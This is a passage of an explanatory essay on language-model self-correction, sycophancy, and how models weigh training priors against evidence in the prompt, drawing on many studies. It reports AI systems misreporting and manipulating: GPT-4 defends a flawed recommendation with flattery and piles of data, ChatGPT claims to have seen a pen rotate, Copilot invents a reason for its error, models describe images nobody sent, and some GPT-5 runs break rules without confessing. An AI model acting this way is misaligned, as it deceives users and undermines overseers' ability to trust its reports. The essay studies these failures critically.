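How well self-review works also depends on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods on seven sets of questions. One method, Reflexion, lowered average accuracy on questions combining several facts from 80.8% to 69.5% when models used it alone, but raised it to 88.0% when they also had outside tools. Several methods that relied only on the model itself helped, especially on difficult science questions. Models with built-in reasoning gained little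 from any of the methods and took longer.

### Whether reasoning models change their minds

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" without being asked, which can look like the self-criticism that critics say is missing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether these checks change the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models working on mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every possible answer in them. They counted all the text after the first possible answer as reflection.

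More than 90% of the models' reflections on their own answers repeated the previous answer. In most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Many of these answers were right, so confirming them wasn't a failure. The study also measures only what happens after a model has reached an answer, so a mistake the model fixes halfway through a calculation counts as part of the first attempt. This may be why reasoning models recover well from Tsui's planted errors but rarely overturn their own conclusions.

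Reflection helped models more in their training examples than in their replies. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on six answers made the models 4.05 points more accurate, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The examples seem to have taught the models more ways to solve a problem but very little about how to correct a wrong answer.

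*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that most reflection after an answer was shallow monitoring that seldom led to a substantial revision. Prompting the models to reflect more fully fixed 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed. As with "Wait", this result covers only answers already known to be wrong and does not measure the harm to correct ones.

### Training models to correct themselves

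Developers can also reward good revisions during training. Google DeepMind researchers did this with SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Training on examples of corrections had worked badly, partly because models learned to leave their first answers almost unchanged. SCoRe instead has the model attempt each problem twice, and adds a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it makes a right answer wrong.

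Before this training, reviewing its own answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterward, reviewing them raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. This improved mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share it spoiled this way fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 15%.

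SCoRe trained a model on problems with known answers, but the trained model needed no answer key to review its answers to new problems. Developers can therefore train models for intrinsic self-correction. *ScRPO* (2025) similarly includes reflection and correction in reinforcement learning, so that a model learns from the reward when to correct itself.

Mathematical proofs are harder to reward because a faulty argument can reach the right answer, and many proofs have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, using grades from human experts. A second model checked that the faults the first reported were real. DeepSeek then had a proof-writing model grade its own work and rewarded it for accurate grades. The model could therefore earn a higher reward by admitting a flaw than by presenting a faulty proof as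 complete.

The system scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, using many attempts and rounds of checking. This is much stronger evidence of useful self-review than the early experiments provided. But the grader is also a language model, so a proof it accepts may still be invalid.

OpenAI has tried training a model to report what was wrong with its first answer without revising it. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, written after the reply, in which the model lists the instructions it was meant to follow and states whether it followed them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the original reply.

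OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Users can learn from a confession that the model took a shortcut or broke a rule, but only afterward. Confessions also help little when the model has learned a misconception as fact.

### Checks outside the model

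A verifier checks answers without relying on the model's own judgment. Examples include the program that tested GPT-4's plans and test suites for software. The system stops as soon as an answer passes, so a later review can't replace that answer with a worse one. If the verifier accepts only correct answers, the model can make many poor attempts and still produce a reliable result, provided that one of them is right.

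Verifiers work only where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. A test suite may miss a fault that none of its tests covers. In mathematics, researchers can write a proof in a formal language called Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model was or whether it favors its own writing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

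In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of them came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

The same model produced manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. To accept a result with a Lean proof, a reader has to trust the proof checker and the translation of the theorem into Lean. Mathematicians have to check the other arguments themselves, however often the model has reviewed them.

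## What happens when a user objects or asks why

Most people who doubt a chatbot's answer have no proof checker or test suite to run it through, so they tell the chatbot it is wrong or ask why it gave that answer. Unlike a bare request for a review, an objection gives the model the new information that somebody disagrees. How much the model should revise its answer depends on how good the objection is. But models sometimes abandon right answers because of a worthless objection, and sometimes keep wrong answers despite a good one.

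### Giving way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's views even when they are wrong. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measures it by adding a mistaken belief to a question, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." These additions raised error rates in ordinary models, and raised them more in versions trained to sound warm. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Even on questions with no stated belief or emotional content, it was 6.8 points higher.

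Other experiments challenge the model after it answers, as a user does by asking "Are you sure?" In a study in Stuff (2026), models produced true and false statements about a film or book, then judged those statements in a separate conversation. Finally, they were challenged with their own false claims. Models sometimes accepted a claim they had already identified as false, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

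In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to talk models out of facts they could state correctly. One of the researchers recalls in *Persuade AIs* that GPT-4 initially answered almost every question correctly, and that simply repeating the misinformation could mislead GPT-3.5.

University of Arizona researchers studied repetition in more detail in *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (2026), published in Scientific Reports. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and put them to seven models up to 50 times in the same chat. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again.

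With repetition, the models affirmed false statements at rates from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. These rates must count individual replies, because one statement out of 100 would be 1%. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says in the university's announcement (Kelley, in *Study*) that the same faults have not been fixed after three years of work. But the best model's rate was about 1/150 of the worst's, and companies have since replaced all seven models.

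All seven models gave way more often on obscure topics. This helps explain why GPT-4o did much worse in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025). Under sustained misleading persuasion, it answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. A model's training data often states that a square has four sides, but the model may have only a weak expectation about the answer to an exam question, and persuasion changes weak expectations more easily.

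The measurements also have problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable model when the Arizona researchers argued with it, mostly because it answered sarcastically and they could not reliably interpret its replies. Polite replies can be just as hard to score. The speaker in *Persuade AIs* notes that a model which once refused to endorse a flat Earth may now reply that everyone is entitled to their own belief. Such a model has stopped arguing, but it hasn't necessarily changed its answer.

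Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when the researchers showed them the replies again in new conversations. The repetition had evidently not erased the models' knowledge. However, the test included only wrong replies, so a model that rejected every reply would also have scored 100%.

A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test of resistance to falsehoods, but nobody could correct it when it was wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore test models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections.

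### Digging in

Business consultants had the opposite problem when they tried to check GPT-4's work. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, they used the model to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, examines the conversations of 72 consultants, which contained 4,339 prompts. This account follows Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, published by MIT's business school.

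When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 first added more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they asked further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims of credibility and appeals to partnership. The researchers call this persuasion bombing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

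Stackpole (2026), in Harvard Business Review, reports 244 consultants instead of 72. The larger figure may include everyone in the experiment, and the smaller one only those who tried to check the output. State of AI, a consultant's summary, reports that the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's ability. If so, the study shows how the model defends poor answers but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

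Some of this behavior is also what the consultants asked for. A model that gives arguments when asked to justify a recommendation is following instructions. But when a consultant exposed an inconsistency, GPT-4 called the error minor when it should have reconsidered its conclusion. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes this to a design meant for "adoption and stickiness". The transcripts can't show what the designers intended, even if they show that the replies were persuasive.

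The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticize the first system's output.

### How one model can do both

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures in a single model. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. Then they gave it advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, and let it answer again.

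The researchers invented the adviser. They made it agree, disagree or give no answer, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They also either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Replacing the answer removed it from Gemma's context window and so from its memory, which experimenters can't do with a person.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser gave no answer and Gemma's first choice was shown, Gemma never changed its answer, although it was invited to.

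To find out how much Gemma should have moved, the researchers used Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. If *p* is the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. An overreaction of that size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to the adviser's answer.

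The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Adviser | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | +21 | 0 |
| Agrees | +9 | +5 |
| Disagrees | +9 | −30 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident without giving it any new information, a tendency called choice-supportive bias. Disagreement from an adviser made it lose too much confidence. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly canceled out, which brought its confidence closer to the ideal.

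The formula also implies that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and should never change the model's answer. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, the threshold was 92%. Gemma did take the evidence into account, since it switched more often for more accurate advisers, but it gave contrary opinions far too much weight. This is a measured case of the weak form of the second charge, in which the model misjudges the evidence and gives up its learned prior too easily.

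Kumaran and colleagues then ruled out two explanations for the choice-supportive bias. The first was that Gemma simply copied its earlier answer. On the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, it changed its visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with a wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when they had not. The second was that the bias depended on recalling facts from training, but it also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

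But the bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma changed that answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. When Chen and colleagues relabeled errors, they also found that models criticized a claim more readily if it did not appear to be their own.

Preference training may have made models too deferential to other people's opinions, but sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results. A sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have when the adviser agreed. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the pattern is not universal. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) also found that the bias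 varies greatly with the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

The experiment may explain why GPT-4 kept defending its recommendation to the consultants. The recommendation stayed visible throughout, and a consultant who asked for clarification was not proposing another brand. That resembles the condition in which Gemma never changed its answer. But someone who repeats a definite false claim offers the kind of opposition that models give too much weight. This is only a guess, since choosing between two latitudes is very different from a business conversation, and some of the consultants did propose alternatives.

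### Why an explanation is not a record

GPT-4 apologized to the consultants but kept its conclusion, so an apology doesn't show that a model has found its mistake. The model generates both the apology and any explanation of the error as new text, with no log of its earlier reasons to consult. Lindsey's injection experiments suggest that a model's earlier internal states can influence what it reports about them, but not reliably.

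In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and compared this process with the model's own explanation. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed that its last digit was 5 from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

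The researchers found that Claude had used a different method from the one it described, though the described method is correct and a user could check the sum with it. Claude had learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but pretraining had adjusted its weights to produce the right total by any method that worked. The two abilities developed separately, so a good explanation is not evidence that the model followed it. If a reasoning model writes the carrying step in its working text before answering, however, that step can affect the result.

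A conversation with Copilot that the lawyer Richard Stevens published in Mind Matters' *Students Beware* shows what this means for errors. Stevens had asked about jury nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant because they consider the law unjust. Copilot gave the Fugitive Slave Act as an example from the Founding Era. Stevens knew of the act of 1850 and objected that it came more than half a century too late. Copilot agreed and called this an "excellent catch".

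When he asked why it had made the mistake, Copilot blamed "conflating two distinct historical periods". This only describes the error again, though it sounds like a cause. Anyone who had read the conversation could have written it without knowing anything about how Copilot produced the first answer.

The correction was incomplete too. While looking for sources to cite, Stevens found that Congress had passed an earlier Fugitive Slave Act in 1793, arguably within the Founding Era, which Copilot had never mentioned. Stevens still thinks the example was bad, because neither act gave people accused of escaping a right to a jury trial. But his objection about the date was partly wrong, and Copilot accepted and praised it, then invented a reason for having been mistaken.

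Copilot also said it does not pass one user's corrections on to others because each update first goes through expert review and tests. The claim that corrections aren't passed on is plausible, since an ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. But a model can't observe how Microsoft reviews its updates, so a user would have to check that part of the explanation against the company's own documents.

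### What asking can tell a user

Asking "why?" is useful when the reply contains something a person can check, such as a source, a date or a calculation. The evidence then comes from the check, so it doesn't matter whether the model really used the reason it gave. Copilot advised Stevens to ask for sources and to specify the period of a law. His question about the Founding Era had already specified the period, but the reply still left out the act of 1793. Asking a probing question can turn up something to check, but the answer may be as unreliable as the original.

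When a model changes its answer, the user learns a little about its confidence. In the latitude experiment, Gemma changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was high. But it also abandoned many high-confidence answers, so a reversal after an objection is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Persistence is also weak evidence that the answer was right, because seeing the answer makes a model more committed to it. Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage may not help much either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that such figures reflect a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

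A better test is to ask the question again in a new chat, without including the first answer or hinting at the preferred one. In a similar condition, where Gemma could not see its choice and received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right on average. A user who wants criticism of a particular answer can paste it into a new chat as somebody else's work, since Gemma did not particularly favor answers from another model. Neither method will expose a misconception that the model repeats every time. For that, the user needs a source outside the chat. Stevens used one to find the act of 1793, which had not come up in a conversation of more than 5,200 words.

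## How learned expectations compete with evidence in the prompt

Stevens had to leave the chat to find the act of 1793. If he had pasted its text into the conversation, Copilot would have had evidence in its context window that conflicted with the answer it had produced from training. The charge that AI systems confuse statistical assumptions with evidence is about how a model handles such conflicts. A model shouldn't always side with the new text, because documents contain errors, and a fact that appeared thousands of times in training may be more reliable than one pasted page. We need a standard for how much evidence should change a model's expectation before we can call its choice a mistake.

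### How far evidence should move an expectation

Bayes' rule, which Kumaran and colleagues used to judge Gemma's changes of mind, provides that standard. For two competing answers, it can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose that nine in ten shoes of a certain design have three stripes and one in ten has four. Someone glances at one of these shoes and gets an impression of four stripes. That impression is 30 times as likely if the shoe has four stripes as if it has three. Before the glance, three was a good assumption, with odds of 9 to 1. The impression multiplies those odds by 1/30, which leaves 9 to 30, or 0.3. The probability of three stripes is therefore 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, so four is now the better answer.

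A system can go wrong in either direction, and one formula covers both:

odds after = (odds before)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

In Bayes' rule, the weight on prior expectations (*a*) and the weight on the evidence (*b*) are both 1. If either weight is zero, the system's conclusion depends only on the other source.

| How the system treats the shoe | a | b | Probability it gives to three stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
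| Repeats its prior | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Gives the evidence half its weight | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| Forgets its prior | 0 | 1 | 3% |

Most experiments record only the answer, so they can't distinguish a system that ignores the evidence from one that underweights it, because both can give the same answer. Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood ratio, which depends on how reliable the source is, and a chatbot seldom has that information.

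### Documents that contradict the model

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both errors with the same questions. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first with no document and then with an excerpt that contained the answer. They also altered the answer in the excerpt by multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with variants that ranged from plausible to comical, such as "Rob Greene" and "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

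The table covers cases in which either the model's original answer or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

| Model | Document wrong: model followed it | Document wrong: model kept its right answer | Document right: model followed it | Document right: model kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
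| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when a document gave the right one. Far more often, they replaced a correct answer with a false one from the document. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 60% for this error, but that figure holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus made it about half as often.

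Models followed the document less often when its answer was further from their own, or when they had given their own answer a high probability. Both tendencies are in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. A model with a strong prior should need stronger evidence to change its answer, and an absurd figure is more likely to be a misprint than to be correct.

GPT-4o's answers about olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, show how coarse this plausibility check was. Asked for the maximum daily dose for agitation without a document, it answered 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. Given the correct excerpt, it switched to 30 mg. It rejected altered excerpts that gave 3, 12 and 300 mg, returning to 20 mg each time. But it accepted one that gave 45 mg, which is 50% above the correct maximum and an error that a hurried doctor might also miss.

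A model can reason correctly and still follow a false document. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and a document from a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts that answer. If only two answers are possible, the odds for the model's answer fall from 4 to 4/19, a probability of about 17%. The model should follow the document, even though such documents will sometimes be false. The test used up to ten altered versions of each excerpt, so false documents were far more common than they would be in a good reference library. The standard prompt was also based on popular templates for answering from supplied documents. The results show how easily a false document can mislead a model, but because the documents had no stated reliability, the results can't show how much weight the model should have given them.

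GPT-4o also wrote the questions and checked some of them, and mistakes got through. One published example gives the Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 and treats the figure as seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. The minutes were evidently left out, so the "correct" document contained an impossible time.

Wu and colleagues also describe earlier work with different findings. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models tended strongly to answer from what they had learned in training, even when the prompt contained a substitute answer. In 2023 Xie and colleagues found that models could rely heavily on either their training or the context, depending on how the context was framed. It would have been fair in 2021 to say that language models rely on their training over the evidence, but by 2024 that was misleading, at least for short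 written passages.

### Pictures that contradict the model

The older error reappears when the evidence is a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) counting questions about them. One picture showed a chicken with three legs and another an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. The wording of the questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not suggest the familiar answer.

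| What the researchers altered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes on national flags | 9.3% |
| One cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The average score over all seven categories was 17.05%. The illusion questions inflate this average because they have only two possible answers and half of the pictures were unaltered, so a model that always gave the famous answer would score 50% on them. The average over the other six categories was about 11%.

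Vo and colleagues also measured how often replies matched the familiar answer, since wrong answers alone could mean that the models count badly. Replies matched it 75.7% of the time. The models relied less on a picture's details when its subject was easier to identify. Removing the background, which helps to identify the subject, reduced familiar answers to 35.1% and raised accuracy to 38.1%. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points.

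All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but this doesn't prove that they could count, since anyone who knows that chickens have two legs can answer without counting. Even with the background removed, the models got most of the altered pictures wrong, so poor counting explains some of the failures. A probe like those in the research on hidden states gives stronger evidence that the information was available. This simple classifier read the output of the models' vision components and got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The probed models were presumably open ones, since outsiders can't inspect the layers of the five commercial models. In the probed models, at least, the evidence was present after the vision stage but was lost before the answer.

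The patterned grids show that the expectation need not come from training. The researchers invented grids in which the number of dots or tally marks increases toward the center, then changed one cell. Models often gave the count that the surrounding cells implied for that cell. The picture contained both the misleading pattern and the evidence against it.

Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. Showing them examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, didn't help much either, and some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The model o4-mini could also write code to crop and enlarge a picture, but it used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions, and access to them raised its counting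 accuracy by less than two points.

People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some also missed many of the changes. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released during the work, did about as badly as the original five models. All of these models date from 2025.

A pen demonstration has made the same complaint more widely known. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, a YouTuber called FatherPhi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens if someone holds a pen horizontally with both hands and lets go of one end. All three predicted that the free end would swing down. He then did it on live video, gripping the other end so that the pen stayed level. ChatGPT replied that it "saw the pen rotate exactly as expected", and stuck to that answer when he argued with it. Gemini and Grok had similar problems.

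Identifying the pen's color and brand takes only a single still image, but judging whether it moved requires comparing several moments. The chatbots' success with the color and brand therefore doesn't rule out a vision problem, although Science News concludes that it does. They may have had little usable evidence of the movement. If so, it was understandable that they relied on the prior, but not that they claimed to have seen the pen rotate. The video is also one entertainer's selection, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The study that the magazine presents beside it, in which laboratory agents often ignored their own test results, is more serious evidence.

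### Why the form of the evidence matters

The models in *ClashEval* replaced their learned answers with ones stated in the prompt, while models shown a picture of a three-legged chicken still answered that it had two legs. The most likely reason is that the picture takes more work to use. A model can copy a dose of 45 mg straight from a document, but to count the chicken's legs it has to find them, tell them apart and keep count, and the answer "two" is available at once from training.

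This explanation fits Grok's use of a typical interest rate for the rent-to-own television and DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the letters in "DEEPSEEK". In both cases the prompt gave enough information to work out an answer but did not state it.

If this is right, models should follow written claims too readily and neglect evidence that they must first interpret. For example, a confident false sentence on a web page would influence them more than a chart that a careful reader could use to disprove it. The explanation remains a conjecture because the experiments used different models and subjects. A direct test would present the same fact as a sentence and as a picture.

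### Answers with no evidence at all

Removing the evidence altogether gives a cleaner test. If a prompt asks about a picture that wasn't included, any definite answer comes from expectation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes such a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the charts and found that o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT‑5.

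The improvement did not last. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2 gives results for two versions of the test. In the version where some prompts impose a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.1 answered despite the missing picture 34.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. In the version with a lenient format, the figures were 34.1% and 54%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting instruction over stating that the picture was missing.

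The instruction to output only an integer explains part of the result. It leaves a model no permitted way to report a missing chart, and GPT-5.2 answered much less often when it was allowed to report one. But it still answered more than half the time, 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.1 under the same lenient rules. The strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so a model can decline despite such an instruction. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's replies and 7.7% of GPT-5.1's, so an overall rate can reveal little about a particular weakness.

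In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of questions, in 20 categories from medicine to everyday scenes. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models about pictures without supplying them. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in model testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. These rates are far above OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5, but the questions, prompts and possibly the reasoning settings differed, so the results don't contradict each other.

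The researchers call these descriptions mirages to distinguish them from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model gets a detail wrong, such as adding a nonexistent tree to a real photograph. In a mirage, the model describes a photograph nobody sent, so it is wrong about what the conversation contains. The descriptions included car license plates, expiry dates and nodules in the brain. Mirages are the clearest case of a model confusing statistical assumptions with evidence, because it presents an expectation as something it has observed.

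The invented pictures also show that a learned prior can differ greatly from real-world frequencies. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but illnesses together greatly outnumbered it, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Most moles that people photograph are harmless, but pictures in medical texts usually illustrate a disease, and the model has probably learned how often diseases appear in such texts. Someone whose photograph failed to upload could receive a frightening diagnosis based only on those learned frequencies.

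### When guessing passes for seeing

Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six well-known tests of visual understanding after Asadi and colleagues removed the images. Some of this is luck, since many questions are multiple choice. But the wording of a question can also reveal the answer. For example, some X-ray findings are much more likely than others if the question is about a smoker with a persistent cough.

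The researchers trained a small model that can't process images to test how far such clues could go. They trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, this model beat every leading system that was given the X-rays. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percent, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. It had learned patterns in how people and programs wrote the test. In Bayesian terms, it had excellent priors for this test, but it would be useless to a patient whose X-ray contradicted them.

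A further experiment compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 about a missing picture. In one, the model received the question as if the picture were attached. In the other, it was told that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was markedly lower in the second case. Asadi and colleagues suggest that explicitly asking the model to guess makes it more conservative, so it uses fewer clues in the text.

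The experiment therefore shows another way scoring can reward the wrong behavior. A model that responds as if it had seen the picture scores higher than one that reports that it hasn't. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will unintentionally choose the one that treats its expectations as observations.

### What a user believes and what is true

A prompt can also contain evidence about the person who wrote it. If someone writes, "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", the sentence is nearly conclusive evidence that they believe this, but poor evidence that it is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), by researchers at Stanford University, tests whether models distinguish what a writer believes from what is true.

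It has 13 tasks, each with true and false statements. In some, the model has to judge whether a statement is true. In others, it has to confirm that the user, or a third person called Mary or James, believes the statement. Several tasks involve chains of knowledge, such as whether James knows that Mary knows something. Comparing a task's true and false versions shows whether a statement's truth affects answers that should depend only on who believes what.

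They did affect it. Models that readily confirmed a user's true belief often failed to confirm a false one. When asked whether the user believed the claim about the wall, such a model might reply that the wall is not visible from the Moon, which is correct but doesn't answer the question. The models did better when the false belief was Mary's or James's. A later version of the study, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, covered 24 models and again found that they had trouble with first-person false beliefs.

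The researchers' interpretation, that models can't reliably separate belief from knowledge and fact, is open to objection. People hardly ever ask a chatbot what they believe. When someone states a falsehood and then asks about it, they most likely want to know whether it is true, and developers train chatbots to correct misinformation. A model that corrects the user may have understood both the belief and the fact and misjudged only which one the user was asking about. The better results for Mary and James support this reading, because a system with no concept of false belief should fail no matter who holds the belief.

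But the failure matters even on this reading, because the prompt contained a definite answer and the model replied with something it had learned about the world instead. A therapist who asked a chatbot to summarize a patient's beliefs would need them reported accurately, even if they were false. Sycophancy is the opposite problem. When a user suggested that the capital of France was London, models sometimes answered "London" themselves. Models can therefore give a stated belief too much weight when answering a question about the world and too little when asked what the speaker believes.

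### Whether models can learn to weigh evidence

A proper comparison with Bayes' rule requires stating how reliable the evidence is. Kumaran and colleagues did this by giving Gemma an adviser with a known accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted strongly to disagreement but only slightly to agreement. A model that gave all evidence too much weight would have overreacted strongly to both. Gemma responded to the adviser's accuracy, so it was updating on the evidence, but no single pair of weights in the formula describes how.

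Models already contain some of the information needed to better weigh learned expectations against evidence in the prompt. *ClashEval* improved accuracy without new training by taking into account the probabilities a model had given its answers. Like the filters that decline to answer on a model's behalf, this method works outside the model. The result suggests that models often choose the wrong side of a conflict even when their probabilities could help identify the stronger side.

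Longpre and colleagues suggested also changing the model's weights, by training it on texts in which some facts have been replaced, so that the familiar answer is no longer a safe guess. A model trained only on such texts might learn to follow any document, and would then do worse when the document is false. Training on both reliable and unreliable documents would at least reward it for telling them apart.

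Damani and colleagues used a reward for honest confidence. A model gets the highest reward by reporting the probability that its answer is right given everything in the prompt, which is what Bayes' rule calculates. But the method targets the result of good updating, and a model could approach that result with rough rules of thumb, such as being less sure when a prompt is short.

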